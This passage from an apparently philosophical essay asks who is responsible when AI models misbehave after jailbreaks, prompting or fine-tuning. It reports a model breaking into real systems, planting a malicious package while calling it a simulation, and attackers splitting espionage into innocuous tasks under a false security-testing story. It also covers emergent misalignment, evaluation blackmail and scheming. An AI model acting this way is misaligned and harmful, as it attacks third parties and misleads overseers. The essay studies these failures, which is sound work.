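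His tests used DeepSeek R1, an early-2025 model that writes out its reasoning before answering. R1 sometimes wrote down a safety concern in that reasoning and then complied anyway. OpenAI had trained its o1 model to reason explicitly about safety rules, which helped, but the best jailbreaks on one benchmark still succeeded 28% of the time. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed today. The diagnosis could still be right if newer models differ mostly in having more patches.

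If this is right, neither reading fits well. The attack doesn't uncover hidden malice, because it exploits the model's helpfulness, which the developer wanted. But the result isn't clearly out of character either, if nothing in the model had settled which norm should take priority. Similarly, someone who has never considered whether to lie for a friend isn't acting out of character whether she lies or refuses.

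### Changing the persona

A prompt can also change the character a model plays. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether prompts alone produce the same behaviour. They either told a model in its system prompt to be evil, or left the system prompt unchanged and put eight questions with evil answers before the user's question. They then gave it 2,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot use, and another model scored how evil the replies were from 0 to 100.

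Across four models, the instruction to be evil produced an average score of about 50 and the eight examples about 17. Versions fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 28. Eight examples were enough to make the models noticeably nastier on unrelated questions without changing their weights. This generalisation is less surprising than generalisation from narrow fine-tuning, because the examples were openly evil answers to open-ended questions.

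The pattern of bad answers also differed. In the fine-tuned models, evil declined as prompts became less similar to the training data, with an average correlation of about −0.75, where −1 would mean that evil fell consistently with distance. The average was −0.08 for the evil instruction and +0.43 for the examples. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from giving a model an evil persona. However, the correlations varied a lot between models. For Olmo, one of the four, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 with fine-tuning, so the two looked the same on this measure.

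A model that gives evil answers after someone tells it to be evil is following an instruction, so its answers are weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. The eight examples are a harder case because they contained no instruction, only a pattern that the model continued. If a person turned cruel after overhearing eight cruel remarks, her cruelty might have come from the people she overheard, but being so easily influenced would be a trait of her own.

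### Separating a model's position from the user's

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, found a way to measure the two influences separately. They used 220 questions without a correct answer, on subjects from student debt to software design, and tested six models. They first made each model choose a side, six times per question, and treated its usual choice as its position. In fresh conversations, they then asked it to do one of the following:

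- argue for a side that the user named;
- discuss someone else's decision with a user who leaned one way;
- advise a user who faced the decision and leaned one way.

Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the tested model's own side. Let s₁ be the score when the user favours the model's side, and s₂ the score when the user favours the other side. Then

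m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2 and d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2,

where m measures the influence of the model's position and d the influence of the user's. A model that always backs the user scores +4 and −4, so m = 0 and d = 4. One that always backs its own side scores +4 both times, so m = 4 and d = 0.

When the user asked for an argument, all six models supplied it at nearly full strength whichever side they had chosen themselves, with an average d of 3.87 and m close to zero. When the user instead wanted help with a decision on public policy, the GPT, Ministral and Qwen models mostly went along with the user, and Grok pushed its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%, so Muse had far more strong positions to withhold.

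Pradhan and colleagues could examine the internal activity of the three models with open weights. Ministral followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier reading its internal activity could identify with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53, which side Ministral itself would choose. The researchers also pushed the internal activity away from the model's own side. When the user wanted help thinking a decision through, this reversed the advice from Qwen and Ministral but hardly affected Muse. It made almost no difference when the user had asked for an argument. At full strength, the push also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but at half strength, 96% were readable and the advice still moved in the same direction.

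A "position" here means how a model answers when forced to choose, which needn't be a belief. A forced choice is also just another prompt, so a sceptic can ask why that answer should count as the model's own. The internal evidence partly answers this objection, but it covers only three models, and the classifier may partly have picked up a general assistant persona.

None of these requests was a jailbreak, but the result helps in thinking about jailbreaks. Text that a user demanded is poor evidence of what the model would otherwise write. But how readily a model supplies such text is a trait of that model, and it varies between models given the same request. Both readings can therefore be right about a single output, which may be out of character in its content and still show how readily the model complies.

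B could test its assistant in a similar way, by holding the facts about the customer fixed and varying only which fund the adviser wants to sell. If the recommendation follows the adviser's wishes, the assistant is too compliant. If it changes only when the facts change, C's lies about her wealth and experience deceived it.

### Two cases of false context

Attackers can also lie to a model about the situation without trying to change its norms or persona. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping to test defences. They also split the operation into small technical tasks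 that each looked legitimate in isolation, and hid the wider purpose from the Claude instances that carried them out.

In the second case, which involved no attacker, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It later found a fourth incident. The tests were hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and they could reach it.

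Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and spent much of the session trying to register an account there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software. Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into the company's live database. It kept describing all this in its written reasoning as part of a simulation.

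Anthropic at first suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In its fuller study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic withdrew this and said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now judges the conduct misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and because they pursued the task even when this could do harm.

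The evidence of bias is fairly strong. Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the individual results that the original had received, without the surrounding history, and the fresh instances judged 79% of those results to come from real systems. During the incident, the original clearly acknowledged signs that its environment was real in about 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, and then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. So it did some of the deliberation that Millière wants from models, but reached the conclusion that let it continue.

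Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 and other models the record up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to the plan, and sampled their next step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of samples, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so every time. All the models received the same text, so the difference came from their weights. The test covers only one step, and the other models were continuing a history that Mythos 5 had written, but it is good evidence that the prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

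### When a false belief excuses

Suppose a gamekeeper tells a hunter that a wood is closed to walkers, and the hunter fires at a rustling bush and hits a walker. If she had no sign anyone was there, most people would blame the gamekeeper. If she had glimpsed a red jacket and told herself it was probably a dummy, they would blame her too.

The hunter's belief excuses her only if she had good enough reason to hold it, given what she could see and how much harm a mistake would do. It also has to be the reason she fired. If she would have fired even on learning that there might be a walker in the bush, her mistake about the wood is no excuse. With people, this second condition is usually a matter of guesswork. With a model, investigators can change the evidence, run it again from the same point and see what it does. Anthropic did this for the three models it studied in depth, with these results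 for two of them:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Effect on the model's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | No clear change |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Abandoned the original upload route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Acted against the target in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
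| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | About 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Stopped acting against the target in every run |

Just before committing to the upload, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 88% of runs with the technical signs, compared with about 11% without them. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. It changed its behaviour when it was certain the target was real but not when it saw this as a serious possibility, which is roughly what people mean by recklessness.

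Follow-up questions produced a similar result. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, which is far too high a risk of breaking into a stranger's computer for the sake of a practice exercise. When Anthropic's questioner asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2%. In 56% of the cases where Anthropic challenged such an admission, the model retreated to saying that it was certainly in a simulation. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

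Tools that read Mythos 5's internal activity found weak signs that it represented the systems as real while writing that they were simulated, though Anthropic considers this inconclusive. If the signs are right, Mythos 5 wasn't deceived. Otherwise, it was deceived largely because it dismissed the evidence, so it has little excuse in either case.

Claude Opus 4.7 was different because its mistake was about permission. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, since it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. It stopped when someone told it clearly that access was forbidden, so its behaviour depended on believing it had permission. That belief was still careless, because in reruns of the key moments its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

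One good decision is weak evidence of what a model is like. An internal research model stopped attacking after it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and it never stopped when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictitious one.

Claude has a better excuse in the espionage campaign, because the attackers deceived it and hid the evidence that would have exposed them. An instance that only checked whether a login worked may have had no reason to be suspicious. But some later tasks, such as sorting stolen records by their intelligence value, fitted the cover story badly. Anthropic published no transcripts of the campaign and no reruns with altered evidence, so it is hard to say whether any instance saw enough to recognise the deception. The attackers are to blame in any case, but that doesn't settle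 whether their deception would help a developer in court.

C's claim that a supervisor had approved the fund falls between these cases. If the assistant had only C's word, the lie is a fair excuse for a mild recommendation but a weaker one for putting most of a customer's money into a risky fund. If it could also open the customer's file but ignored her age and savings, it behaved more like Mythos 5.

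### Who may direct a model

We can also judge these cases by the developers' own rules. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, ranks the parties much as OpenAI's *Model Spec* does, with Anthropic first, then operators, then users. The order isn't strict, and operators may not turn Claude against the users it is serving. Under both documents, instructions that the model finds in a web page or file have no authority of their own.

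These rankings separate jailbreaks from prompt injections more clearly than the two readings do. A user who jailbreaks a model is entitled to give it instructions but has asked for more than users are allowed to. Someone who plants a prompt injection has no authority to instruct the model, so a model that follows the planted text has mistaken whom it works for.

However, the rankings cover instructions, not facts. The people running Anthropic's tests were entitled to tell Claude to attack a fictional company, but this didn't make it true that there was no internet access. C's standing as a user doesn't make it true that the customer is wealthy, either. A model can follow the right person's instructions and still be reckless in relying on that person's factual claims.

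"Out of character" can mean unlike the character a developer intended or unlike the character the model actually has. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be especially careful before deciding that a situation isn't real. Mythos 5's behaviour departed from the character Anthropic wanted it to have, but not obviously from the one it had. Training seems to explain part of the difference. Anthropic had prepared a few training tasks that rewarded accepting failure when a task was impossible, but it released a version of Mythos 5 trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. The company now thinks this was a mistake.

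### Do contrived tests exaggerate?

Much of what people believe about models' bad tendencies comes from artificial scenarios. In one well-known test, a model playing a company's assistant learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed the employee. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, object that the researchers had put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways for it to reach its goal. The test shows that models can do such things, but gives little evidence of how often they would in less contrived circumstances.

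They also think that a menacing story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. If researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then to shut itself down, it may waver between the two instructions. It might waver just as much if they told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better, but nobody would see that as a threat. They compare models to actors, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence in real life.

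The comparison with an actor only partly supports the view that prompts make models act out of character. An actor has a character of their own apart from their roles, but Summerfield and colleagues argue that models have no unique character and can take on many roles. If they are right, a model can take on a different role from its usual one, but it can't really be out of character.

The criticism has spread beyond academic papers. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, who accused evaluators of designing tests to get headlines. It also quotes José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on evaluation and thinks the field is "in disarray".

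Evaluators have responded partly by removing the pressure. For *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran its scenarios both with and without a strong instruction to pursue a goal. It found that more capable models schemed more often, though the rates varied a lot between tasks. In October 2026, Apollo tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon for covert actions and deception without explicit goal instructions. Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models, but Apollo was less confident in this result because Argon also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and once greeted the evaluators reading its reasoning.

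Removing the instruction answers the objection that the model was only doing as it was told, but it doesn't make the scenario realistic. In an unrealistic scenario, a model may behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. Anthropic also warns that its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

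Anthropic's artificial tests before release had missed the problem. None of its hacking exercises had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real or simulated. The incidents also weaken the comparison with actors, who normally know when they have left the stage. Mythos 5 kept playing its role inside real companies' systems, so we can't dismiss a model's behaviour as acting just because it thinks the situation is fictional.

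## Does fine-tuning add new dispositions or bring out ones already there?

Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could add a disposition the developer never put there. Suppose company B's fine-tuning had made its financial assistant dishonest. Company A would want to say that B caused the dishonesty, while B would argue that it was already in A's model. The best evidence on this question comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

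### Insecure code and its controls

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant replies with insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Most of its answers were therefore still acceptable, and the rate depended heavily on the questions.

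The most important control used nearly identical code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code as material for a security course. After fine-tuning on this version, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't be what made the first model praise dictators, and the difference lay in what the code implied about its author.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it with training data on many other subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar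 degree, so the effect isn't just a loss of learned refusals.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scored the model's own answers and gave wrong ones higher scores. A score carries far less information than a written example, but the scores were enough to produce broad misalignment. They take this as a hint that training drew on something the model already represented.

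### Choosing among characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop that idea into a general account of AI assistants. To predict the next words of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to learn how different kinds of people behave, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each further training example works as evidence about who the Assistant is. Training on an answer to a request should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

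The logic is that of updating odds:

odds after = odds before × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | honest).

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to provide unsafe code unasked. Three examples make the odds even, and a few more make malice nearly certain. If the user asked for unsafe code for a class, both programmers would provide it, so the odds wouldn't change. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but the calculation shows how the same code could have such different effects. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying with one praised for playing a bully in the school play.

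The theory also covers why fine-tuning a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. A person who uses those names is more likely to say that there are 38 states. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. Of 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after bad fine-tuning and turned each one up in the original model. The feature with the strongest effect responded to speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made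 ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the next strongest features were related to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that the easiest way for the model to fit the training is to strengthen a villain character it already contains. This makes bad code more probable, which is what the training rewards, but it also strengthens the villain's other traits. Training on only 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour.

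Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on GPT-4o's pretraining data, so it describes any change in terms of features that pretraining had already produced. As Vetter and colleagues say of their own similar search, this kind of search can show which existing features became stronger or weaker but not whether fine-tuning created new ones. Wang and colleagues were therefore likely to find a villainous character that was already in the model.

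Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when an "evil" disposition forms in OLMo-3, an open model whose developer published snapshots from throughout its training. At each snapshot they subtracted the model's average internal activity when writing as a harmless character from its activity when writing as an evil one. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. A usable "evil" direction had formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, so at least in this model it existed long before the assistant did. Post-training made the model less evil, mostly at the stage where the developer trains on people's preferences between answers, but adding the early directions to the finished assistant still made it more evil.

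### Removing the pattern and adding it

None of this proves that emergent misalignment depends on an existing pattern. Nadaf tested for this dependence in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight assistant, and identified the pattern before any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf first had the model write an answer under a neutral system prompt, then ran the same words through the model twice more, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the words were identical, any difference in internal activity had to reflect who was supposed to be speaking. Across four unrelated subjects, including programming, these differences largely lay in the same few directions. Such directions form a subspace, a small part of the thousands of dimensions in which the model's activity can vary. About 82% of the shared part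 lay outside the directions that track writing style.

Nadaf then fixed the subspace and intervened on it in several ways. If h is the model's internal activity at some layer and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then

h′ = h − UUᵀh

removes the part of the activity that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest. Doing this at every step of fine-tuning forces the model to learn from the bad advice without using the pattern. Adding the pattern to an untouched model tests whether it is enough to cause misbehaviour with no fine-tuning at all.

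| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pattern throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% of answers misaligned | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% when removing random directions |
| Add the pattern to the untouched model | Up to 45.4% misaligned, rising with the amount added | No misalignment from a random direction of equal size |
| Stop fine-tuning from changing the weights along the pattern | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% with no restriction |
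| Remove the pattern only after fine-tuning | Misalignment falls by 36% | Almost no change when removing random directions |

The third result can be consistent with the first, even though they seem to conflict, because a change in weights isn't the same as a change in activity. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. Nadaf deleted the part of the gradient that lay along the pattern, and this made no difference. Fine-tuning apparently adjusts other weights so that the existing pattern becomes active more often. The two tests weren't perfectly matched, because the gradient test trained only two of the seven kinds of weight matrix that the activity test trained.

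Together, the first two results are strong evidence that the pattern matters, and the random comparisons make it hard to explain them as side effects of altering the model. The results are weaker evidence about what the pattern is. With the pattern removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice Nadaf was training it to give, and its score on that task dropped from 0.902 to 0.000. The removal may therefore have prevented misalignment by taking away the model's ability to play any bad character. The last row is another reason for caution, because roughly two thirds of the misalignment remained when Nadaf removed the pattern after training. Something else may be causing the misalignment by then, or the later removal may just be a weaker intervention.

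Nadaf's model also failed to reproduce the original experiment's key contrast between insecure code and the same code in an educational setting. In the first step of training, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the educational version did. But by the end, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. In this model, what the code implied about its author had either no visible effect on behaviour or the opposite effect to the one in the original experiment.

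The pattern came from the original developer, but it is unclear whether pretraining or post-training produced it, because Nadaf extracted it from a finished assistant. The OLMo-3 results make pretraining more likely, though OLMo-3 is a different model.

### Signs of damage and of something new

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which bad behaviours they showed. This does not fit neatly with the idea that fine-tuning only selects a villainous persona the model already has, because one would then expect much the same persona whatever the bad examples were about.

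Li and colleagues, whose comparison with prompted evil appeared earlier, found that changing only the format of the training examples, by recasting bad advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different fine-tuned models, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions scored 0.77 for two versions of one model, fine-tuned on bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 for the medical version and one fine-tuned on insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical version, its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 4% to 15%.

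Nadaf did find that three misaligned models had shifted in nearly the same direction. But all three had been fine-tuned on bad advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and Li and colleagues would expect the shifts to be similar in that case. Before fine-tuning, a model may well already contain a pattern of recklessness that different datasets can bring out, and each dataset may bring out other things as well.

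Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had models role-play 100 different people and answer 30 moral questions as each one, on a scale from 0 to 5, with every question asked ten times. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before it was fine-tuned on insecure code and in 73% afterwards. Its answers also became less consistent. After fine-tuning, repeated answers differed by at least four points in 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with none before.

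When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play a toxic character, the models rated care and fairness low, while most of the versions fine-tuned on insecure code rated them high. Fine-tuning wouldn't obviously have this effect if it had simply made a villainous persona take over. The fine-tuned models also did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge, so they hadn't just become less capable.

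However, much of the damage came from fine-tuning itself. GPT-4o also chose the ends of the scale in 48% of answers after fine-tuning on *secure* code. Across four model families, the measured stability of answers fell by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code. On that measure, the extra harm from insecure code looks real but modest. Costa and Vicente accept that selection and collapse can happen together.

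### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

A model that has taken on a villain's persona should also describe itself as a villain, or at least describe itself consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data, then showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

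The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time, but they still gave harmful answers. When the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, the insecure-code version gave harmful answers to 65% of questions, the legal version to 92% and the security version to 97%, compared with 87 to 93% for the versions that chose the misaligned description. When shown one of its own harmful answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write, the insecure-code version picked its own only 14% of the time.

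The selection account could still be right if these models took on a character who lies about himself. But it would then fit both confession and denial, so it couldn't predict which one a model would give. Weckauff and colleagues found early signs of a simpler explanation. The internal directions for harmful conduct and for self-description were nearly unrelated in every version, so fine-tuning could change one without much changing the other.

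This matters for ownership on Frankfurt's view. The insecure-code version looks rather like his unwilling addict, who acts on a desire he doesn't want to have, but it could equally have kept the old Assistant's way of describing itself after its conduct changed. Its protests are therefore not evidence that its bad behaviour isn't its own, nor are the financial version's confessions evidence that it owns its bad behaviour.

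### What the fine-tuning data contributes

Vetter and colleagues tested whether text about villains is enough to bring out villainous behaviour in a model. They took the web documents that most strongly activated the misbehaviour features in their models, cleaned them up into conversations and fine-tuned on those. This did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also produced incoherent text about a third of the time. They then had a language model write new questions and answers on the same themes. Fine-tuning on these produced misaligned answers in up to 10.8% of cases, with fewer incoherent ones. Similar synthetic conversations based on random web pages produced less misalignment.

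Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties a character learned in pretraining to the role of assistant. A model can train on text about villains without behaving like one. Teaching it that the *assistant* talks like a villain takes a different kind of training. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the question-and-answer format or some quality of machine-written text caused the effect.

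Fine-tuning data can cause misalignment without looking harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on false answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted the answers by how wrong they were. A mildly wrong trivia answer might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and a severely wrong one that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on the mildest arithmetic errors, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time, compared with more than 60% after training on the most severe.

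The misalignment seems to depend on training the model to assert things it still represents as false. After fine-tuning, the model wrote wrong answers in its own words but still gave the true ones higher probability in a multiple-choice test. The researchers then taught the model a false outcome for each of 12 recent events, using two sets of training answers. One set came from a model told to assert the falsehood, and the other came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The story-based answers produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and fine-tuned models that still represented the true outcome more strongly tended to be more misaligned.

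A supporter of persona selection can easily reply that someone who keeps asserting what he knows to be false is a liar, so training selects a liar. Dishonesty was among the traits that rose most. But researchers couldn't tell from measurements of persona directions in the training data which of the two versions would do more harm. The selection account explains the result afterwards but did not predict it, which is a fair complaint about much of this work. The harm also depends on both the training data and what the model already knows, since the same sentence could be a lie to a model that knows it is false and ordinary news to one that doesn't.

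### If A supplied the pattern and B selected it

The experiments support a distinction between a pattern and a disposition. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf's model contained the pattern but gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. Similarly, someone may know every swear word in the language but start using them only after a year on a building site, where she picks up the habit of swearing without learning any new words. If owning a behaviour means having a standing tendency towards it, emergent misalignment belongs to the fine-tuned model and not to the original, whether or not they count as the same system.

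B can't easily shift the blame to A by arguing that B only switched on what A had built. Any model trained on a broad sample of human writing will learn about villains, and it needs to. A financial assistant that couldn't represent a swindler would be poor at warning anyone about one. A's model also learned about villains from novelists and people on internet forums, so if supplying the pattern were enough for blame, most of the blame would pass through A to them.

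Controlled comparisons show more clearly what each party contributed. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same OpenAI model on nearly identical code, but only one became broadly misaligned. OpenAI's contribution was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Vetter and colleagues held the data fixed and varied the model. When they fine-tuned four models on the same bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from about 21% to 35%. So the original developer's choices may affect how badly a third party's fine-tuning turns out, even though the third party's data triggered the misalignment.

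A therefore still bears some responsibility, because of what it knew and could have done rather than because the pattern existed. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the eventual assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. A developer is careless if it knows this and ignores it, or if it lets customers fine-tune on its own computers and never examines the internals of the resulting models. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the usual test questions still revealed no misalignment.

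B's share doesn't depend on B having wanted a crook. A fine-tuner could cause broad misalignment while trying to correct a few facts, and the usual checks on training data would give little warning. Llama Guard, a program that screens text for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of any of the false-fact datasets in the study by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. B would then be innocent of malice but perhaps not of negligence, because it could have asked the finished assistant some unrelated questions before selling it. (When a fine-tuner takes on a developer's *legal* duties is a separate matter.)

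Those questions might not have revealed a problem with B's actual assistant. B trained it on records of human conversations, and evidence from Vetter and colleagues suggests that these are less likely than machine-written examples to cause broad misalignment. The assistant's fault also appeared only when an adviser misled it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that misalignment tied to a particular context would be much harder to catch than broad misalignment, so B would have had to test the assistant with the half-truths its users were likely to tell.

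## Is an altered model still the same system?

The comparison between fine-tuning and brainwashing assumes that the same system exists before and after. Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her values replaced, was a victim because she existed before the change and still exists after it. If company B's fine-tuning made a new system out of company A's model, no system had its values replaced. The new system started out gullible, much as Mele's imaginary instant agents start out with whatever psychology their makers give them.

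Blame for a past act also requires persistence. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) takes this point from John Locke, who called "person" a "forensick term", meaning roughly that we use it to decide who is responsible for what. Someone can deserve blame for last year's fraud only if she committed it, and she has to keep a promise only if she made it.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies work with models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the AIs routed traffic through a defence contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the route. Arbel and colleagues argue that if the law wants to discourage an AI from acting badly, the penalty has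 to fall on the AI that acted. They treat this as a separate problem from finding the responsible human. B is the same company before and after it fine-tunes the model, so doubts about the model's identity don't excuse B.

### What "the system" could mean

A customer who says "the assistant" gave her bad advice could mean the weights, a running copy of the model, the conversation, a persona or a product.

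The weights are the most exact candidate for the system, since two sets of weights are either identical or not. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises three objections to this candidate from the philosopher David Chalmers. First, weights are just numbers, and they do nothing until a computer runs them. Second, they stay fixed during a conversation, although whatever the customer is talking to seems to take in new information. Third, the same weights behave so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits them all.

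A running copy on a particular machine does act, but it doesn't match what the customer is talking to either. A provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip often handles many people's conversations at once.

A product name is easy to follow, but we learn little from it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that some versions of GPT-5 send messages within one conversation to different internal models. The product also lasts only as long as the seller keeps selling something under that name, so if the product were responsible for a behaviour, the seller could end the responsible party's existence by renaming it.

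Of the candidates, philosophers have developed the conversation and the persona furthest. Alexander and Simon doubt that personas provide the kind of identity that accountability needs, at least in current models. Billions of short-lived copies of a model may share a character, but that doesn't make one copy answerable for what another did. They think identity would be easier to establish for a robot that can't be backed up and whose own hardware holds its memory and does all its thinking and no other system's.

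### Does anything last from one reply to the next?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists even through a single conversation. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his argument at length. He argues that each reply is a separate event, perhaps in Vancouver the first time and Virginia the next, and that only the transcript connects them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Detailed notes passed between the doctors improve the patient's care, but she still hasn't seen the same doctor twice. On his view, the feeling that one companion is present throughout is an illusion.

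Birch's opponents mostly rely on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit called two stages of a life psychologically connected if there are direct links between them, such as remembering an experience, keeping a belief or carrying out an intention. They are psychologically continuous if overlapping chains of such links join them. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being eight, but she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being twenty-five, and so on back to childhood.

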